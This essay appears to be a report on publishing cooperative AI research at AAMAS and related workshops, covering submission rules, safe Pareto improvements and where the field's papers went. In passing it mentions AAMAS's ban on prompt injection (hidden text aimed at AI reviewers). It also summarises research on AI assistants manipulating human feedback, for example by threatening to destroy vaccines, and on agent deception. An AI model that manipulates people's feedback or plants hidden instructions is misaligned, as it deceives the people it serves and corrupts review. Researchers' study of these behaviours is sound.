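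| Doctoral consortium | 31 December for the abstract, 8 January for the rest | 1 February | A PhD student's research |
| AAMAS workshop paper | 24 January (recommended) | 28 February (recommended) | Set by each workshop |

Demonstrations suit someone who has built a negotiation platform or a testing environment. In 2026 the track accepted 44 of 67 submissions, and each accepted demonstration would get a place in the proceedings, according to the AAMAS call. An author had to show the system live and in person. PhD students new to the field may get more from the doctoral consortium, where each participant would have an established researcher as a mentor, according to AAMAS's 2026 *Doctoral Consortium* call.

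If the main track rejects a paper on 21 December, its authors will have 34 days before the recommended workshop deadline, which is enough time to address the reviewers' main points.

### Avoidable rejections

Most desk rejections in 2026 were for breaking anonymity or similar rules. Authors can easily leave their names in supplementary files, for instance in code comments or a folder path. Under AAMAS's *Submission Instructions* for 2026, they also had to leave out acknowledgements, because thanking a funder could reveal who wrote a cooperative AI paper. They had to refer to their own earlier work in the third person and avoid linking to material outside the submission.

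The page limit is eight pages plus references, but the 2027 guidance is inconsistent about whether appendices count towards it. According to the AAMAS reviewer guidelines, they do not, while according to the program chairs' questions and answers, an appendix in the main paper does. The safest option is to put every appendix in a separate supplementary file.

In 2026, AAMAS let authors use AI to polish text and write code for experiments. If AI had helped with hypotheses or methods, they had to describe this in the paper and give the prompt, the tool and its version. Inappropriate use is also a ground for desk rejection in 2027. Authors who did not keep their prompts should say so and describe what they used the tool for. The program chairs warn them not to reconstruct prompts from memory. Anyone using a model to help prove the haggling theorem would therefore need to save the whole conversation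 from the day it first suggests a lemma. AAMAS also forbids prompt injection, hidden text meant to influence an AI system that reads the paper.

For 2027, authors may not have the same paper under review at another archival venue. Sending it to a non-archival workshop at the same time therefore appears to be acceptable, but sending it to the Alignment Journal before 21 December would break the rule. The 2026 rule was broader and covered any work under review "elsewhere". The organisers also reserved the right that year to share submissions with other AI conferences to find duplicates.

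AAMAS's *Reciprocal Reviewer Policy* requires each submission to name a qualified author who will review for the conference, unless no author qualifies or every qualified author already has a senior role there. AAMAS may reject the paper if that author does not finish the assigned reviews.

Authors should settle the abstract and the author list early. The 2026 rules banned placeholder abstracts because the chairs use abstracts to assign reviewers. The rules also gave both the abstract deadline and the paper deadline as the last date for changing authors, so it is best to have the full list ready by the earlier one.

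### Preprints and forum posts

AAMAS allows authors to post a preprint under their own names before or during review. The preprint does not count as archival publication, and authors have not broken the anonymity rule if a reviewer comes across it. The 2026 instructions added that the submission should not cite the preprint and that authors should not actively promote the paper to a global audience during review.

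Neither the 2026 AAMAS instructions nor the 2027 reviewer guidelines and Q&A mention forum posts. AAAI, by contrast, explicitly accepts early versions on social media and personal websites, provided they do not mention the submission to AAAI. AAMAS should not object to a post published before submission, since the post is not archival. Posting during review is riskier, because a post is meant to attract readers and comments, and a program chair could reasonably call that promotion. It is therefore safer for an author who wants forum comments to post well before the October deadline, which also leaves time to use them, or to wait for the decision in December.

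## Whether these venues bring in readers and researchers

A venue can help a field grow by showing its problems to people with the right skills, giving students publications that employers recognise, and finding future reviewers and organisers. The first Cooperative AI workshop brought in organisers for the second, and AAMAS has given ideas from AI safety a permanent place in the academic literature. It is much less clear whether either venue has attracted researchers with no earlier connection to the subject. In the best-documented case, labs and fellowships seem to have recruited most of the researchers.

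### An idea from AI safety reaches AAMAS

That case is the safe Pareto improvement, a way to make conflict between two parties' representatives less harmful without changing who gives way. It began at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), which works on reducing suffering, including from conflict between AI systems. According to CLR's page *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed an early version there in unpublished work in 2016. Baumann's blog post *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* followed in 2017.

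Baumann worried that AI systems might threaten each other and then carry out the threats. For example, an extortionist might threaten to kill people to get resources from a system that had learned to care about human preferences. He proposed giving the system an extra, meaningless goal, such as preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. If the system cared enough about this goal, the extortionist would threaten to make a sphere instead. The system might still hand over resources, but if the threat were carried out, it would produce a sphere rather than kill people.

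In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) developed a more general version for AAMAS. In their example, two countries want a desert that contains oil. Each parliament leaves the decision to a commission, which can demand the desert or yield it. Both countries will raise an army, because going without one is worse whatever the other country does. This gives the following payoffs, with country 1's first:

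| | Country 2 demands | Country 2 yields |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Country 1 demands | −5, −5 (war) | 2, 0 |
| Country 1 yields | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

The parliaments do not know how their commissions will play this game, and war is possible. They can still protect themselves by giving matching instructions. Under these instructions, neither country raises an army, and each commission either sends its leader to demand the desert or yields it. If both leaders demand it, there is no war, and each country gets a payoff of 1. But the parliaments tell the commissions to treat that outcome as if it were still worth −5, perhaps by tying their pay to that value.

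The commissions must believe that a clash does harm. If they knew it was harmless, both would always demand the desert, and a country that would otherwise have won it for a payoff of 2 would get only 1. With the false belief, they face the same numbers as in the table, so they should make the same choices as before. Each country then does at least as well as before, and better whenever there would have been a war. Each parliament's instruction applies only if the other parliament gives the matching one, since a country that disarmed alone would invite invasion.

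Suppose each commission demands the desert with probability 1/6, which is the game's symmetric equilibrium. War then breaks out one time in 36, and each country's average payoff is 5/6. Under the new instructions, the same clash gives each country 1 instead of −5, so the average rises by 6/36, to 1. The improvement is called "safe" because no choice by the commissions can leave either country worse off, so the parliaments don't need to know the probability.

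The two firms haggling over a used machine could similarly agree in advance that if their agents deadlock, the sale goes ahead at $80,000. The agents would still bargain as though a deadlock meant no sale. Each firm would then gain $20,000 from a deadlock instead of nothing.

The argument depends on the representatives never choosing an option that is worse whatever the other side does, and on their playing games with the same structure in the same way. Someone could object to the second assumption because people often respond to labels and context as well as payoffs. Oesterheld and Conitzer acknowledged this and set context aside. They also noted that a game may have several safe improvements that favour different players, who then have to agree on which to use.

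The AAMAS paper never mentions AI safety. Its keywords include smart contracts, and its references do not include Baumann's post. Only the acknowledgements show the connection, by thanking Baumann and listing CLR, under its old name, as a funder. This framing probably made the paper easier to review, since a game theorist could check it without having an opinion about extortion by AI systems. But a reader who liked the mathematics was unlikely to discover the safety problem behind it.

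The connection is more explicit in later papers. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025), also at AAMAS, lists "Cooperative AI" as a keyword and begins its introduction with AI systems instead of countries. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) cites both Baumann's post and a CLR research agenda.

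### Who took the idea further

Oesterheld and Conitzer kept expanding the paper after the conference. Their December 2021 draft added a case in which only one of two robot owners has to change a robot's instructions. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022) then published a journal version in *Autonomous Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*, the conference's sister journal.

The follow-up papers addressed practical gaps. DiGiovanni and colleagues asked whether self-interested players would choose to use safe Pareto improvements, and found conditions under which they always would. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025), by Nathaniel Sauerberg and Oesterheld, studied commitments that others can verify afterwards. It appeared at AAAI in January 2026, according to Underline, a site that hosts conference talks. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld,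 2026) followed in November, and also let players destroy some of their own payoff, pay each other, or make contracts with outsiders. These additions made safe improvements considerably more common in randomly generated games, and payments between players helped most.

Sauerberg had presented the subject on 26 March 2026, at the first seminar in a series for fellows of the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF). CAIF's *Fellows' Spotlight* (2026) page describes him as a PhD student at the University of Texas at Austin. He had already been a summer research fellow at CLR, a visitor at Conitzer's lab at Carnegie Mellon University, and a scholar in MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. CAIF had also supported Conitzer's lab with $500,000, according to the foundation's list of grants. Sauerberg was later a runner-up for best poster at CAIF's 2026 summer school.

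His path does not suggest that he found the problem by browsing the AAMAS proceedings, and he is not unusual. Every earlier paper on safe Pareto improvements that Sauerberg and Oesterheld list is either by Oesterheld and a co-author or by DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé. DiGiovanni and Clifton have both worked at CLR. Five years after the AAMAS paper, most of the people writing about the idea come from two closely connected groups. The list may be incomplete, and it does not show who read the papers. But it is what one would expect if fellowships and supervisors had brought people in and publication had given them something solid to build on.

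The academic work has been useful to safety researchers. Safe Pareto improvements are now one of the Center on Long-Term Risk's two research streams, according to its *Summer Update 2026*. In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni describes two AI systems that each lock in a demand for 60% of a resource before either can verify what the other has done, which is the haggling problem with much higher stakes. He wants to test whether current models recommend commitments that would rule out a safe improvement later, and to persuade AI companies to keep that option open. He cites the formal work published at AAMAS as the source of the concept.

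### What became of the workshop papers

The 2020 and 2021 workshops were non-archival, so authors could publish the same work elsewhere. The papers below illustrate the range of outcomes, but they are not a random sample and cannot be used to estimate a success rate.

Several papers appeared at major conferences. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) proposed a way to measure the difference between two reward functions, which score how well a system is doing at its task. The method compares the functions directly, without training a system on each one. The paper appeared at ICLR in 2021, as did one on the board game Diplomacy by Jonathan Gray, Noam Brown and others. A paper on D3C, a method for reducing the losses that arise when learning agents each pursue their own interests, appeared at AAMAS in 2022.

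The workshop did little to bring about these papers. Gleave and colleagues had posted a preprint in June 2020, months before the workshop's deadline. Another accepted paper, on how players can learn to reach a correlated equilibrium, was also in the main NeurIPS conference that year and won a best-paper award there. The workshop gave such papers a new audience and perhaps some useful comments.

Other papers seem to have remained preprints, including *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020), which is about one AI assistant that serves several people with different preferences. People might misstate their preferences to get more of what they want. The researchers propose having them do enough of the work themselves that their actions reveal what they value.

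*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) studied agents that both want to cooperate but have different ideas of fairness. In one of its games, two players must choose the same composer. Bach gives them payoffs of 4 and 1, Stravinsky gives each of them 2, and a mismatch gives them nothing. An agent designed to maximise the total chooses Bach, while one designed to help the worse-off player chooses Stravinsky. Both principles are reasonable, but when these two agents play each other, they mismatch and get nothing. Agents that could switch between principles cooperated more often, but still faced a trade-off between cooperating reliably and avoiding exploitation.

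*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* still cited this paper as a preprint in December 2024, so the paper had evidently found readers without being published in any proceedings. Researchers working on safe Pareto improvements cite it too, as a reason to doubt that even very capable AI systems would agree on a fair deal.

Francis Rhys Ward's paper is the most useful for comparing venues because he took it to three. He was its only author at the 2021 workshop. *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2022) then appeared as an extended abstract at AAMAS. In its example, two people each have an AI assistant that makes vaccines and must learn which type its user prefers. One assistant threatens to destroy all the vaccines, so the other user stops giving honest feedback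 and her own assistant cannot learn what she wants. Ward, Toni and Belardinelli suggest designing assistants to assume that people want similar things. Each assistant could then learn about its user from the other person's honest behaviour, and would have less reason to interfere with that behaviour.

Ward (2022) also posted an informal summary on the Alignment Forum that April. It drew two comments, one from Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, and the other Ward's own reply. Shah pointed out that the remedy might work only temporarily, because once an assistant has learned all it can about its user's preferences, it gains nothing more from other people's honest behaviour and again benefits from manipulation. Ward agreed that this was a problem and said he was not sure he endorsed the remedy. He thus got a serious public objection from the forum and a formal publication from AAMAS. A doctoral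 training centre and CLR had funded the work, so here too the support came from outside the venues.

### Reviewers and organisers

There is better evidence that the 2020 workshop recruited organisers. The Cooperative AI Foundation's page for that workshop thanks 49 reviewers, three of whom (Edward Hughes, Natasha Jaques and Kalesha Bullard) were among the five organisers of the 2021 workshop. A fourth organiser, Noam Brown, co-authored the Diplomacy paper accepted in 2020. Most of the second workshop's organisers therefore came from the first, though no third workshop followed.

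The workshops' participants also overlap considerably with AAMAS's organizers. IFAAMAS's *Area Chairs* list for 2026 includes five of the 2020 workshop's reviewers. Kate Larson and Karl Tuyls were two of the four chairs for Generative and Agentic AI, and Noam Hazon, Omer Lev and Alan Tsang were three of the nine for game theory. Larson is also a CAIF adviser. Chris Amato, a panellist at the 2021 workshop, was one of the two program chairs of AAMAS 2026. Bo An, who gave an invited talk at the 2021 workshop, was also an area chair.

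The workshops probably drew on researchers who were already established in multi-agent systems, rather than recruiting these people for AAMAS. Amato, for example, had won a best-paper prize at AAMAS in 2014, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's page for the second workshop. This still helps authors, because some of the people who oversee AAMAS reviews already know what cooperative AI is.

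### Contests, fellowships and submissions

CAIF's figures show that many people will take part in cooperative AI activities. In the 2023 NeurIPS contest, 117 teams made 672 submissions and competed for $10,000 in prizes. The 2024 contest had 197 participants and 878 submissions, according to Tilli. Submissions rose by about 31%, but the number of people may not have risen, since the 2023 figure counts teams and the 2024 figure counts participants. The contests also used different simulated environments. These figures don't measure how many entrants went on to do research in the field.

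CAIF also received 150 applications for its first 16 PhD fellowships. This suggests that more students want to work on cooperative AI than CAIF can fund, though some may have wanted funding for research they already had in mind. At the 2024 summer school, 74% of attendees reported that it had increased their motivation to pursue a career in cooperative AI. This is encouraging, but it is weak evidence of what they will do a few years later. Tilli wrote in March 2025 that many of CAIF's grants had not yet finished and that it was still early to judge their long-term impact.

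AAMAS received 1,455 full-paper submissions for 2026, about 50% more than its previous record, according to Papadopoulos. That implies an increase of nearly 500 papers. The new Generative and Agentic AI area received at most 191 submissions, so most of the growth must have come from other areas.

Cooperative AI may have helped AAMAS attract more papers, but general interest in AI agents is a simpler explanation. Of the 102 workshops that NeurIPS accepted for 2026, 23 have "agent" or "agentic" in their titles, and most of those are about topics such as medicine, robotics or reliability. AAMAS has "Autonomous Agents" in its name, so it would probably have attracted more papers even if nobody had coined the term "cooperative AI".

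### Work that went elsewhere

Some of the field's most prominent recent work did not go through AAMAS. The Cooperative AI Foundation published *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, by Hammond and colleagues, as a report. This format suits the foundation's 2024 strategy, which aimed to overcome the limited attention that cooperative AI received in universities, AI companies and governments (Cooperative AI Foundation, 2024). Officials and company staff are more likely to read a free-standing report than conference proceedings. The foundation evidently did not think it needed AAMAS to reach its most important readers.

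Experiments with language-model agents often go to workshops at machine-learning conferences. The ICLR 2026 Workshop on Multi-Agent Learning and Generative AI, held in Rio de Janeiro in April, accepted 57 papers. Going by the titles, perhaps a dozen were about cooperation, bargaining or deception among agents. They included a benchmark of cooperation between coding agents, a study of deception in auctions, and a paper reporting that organisations of AI agents are more effective but less aligned than individual agents. Many of the others used several agents with no conflicting interests to do one job, such as answering medical questions.

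This month's NeurIPS workshops offer a similar mix. "The Agentic Web" is about networks of agents, "Meta Agents" is about agents that manage other agents, and "SocialAgent" is about social reasoning and simulation. "DynaFront" includes the dynamics of games, and "Trustworthy AI for Good" has a special theme on cooperative AI. These are only five of the 102 workshops, but an author with an experiment on bargaining models can still find a suitable audience at NeurIPS without a dedicated Cooperative AI workshop.

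Some of these papers may reach AAMAS later through its outreach. For now, much of the experimental work on language-model agents doesn't appear at AAMAS, and most of the game theory doesn't appear at the machine-learning workshops, so a researcher would have to follow both to keep up with both kinds of work.
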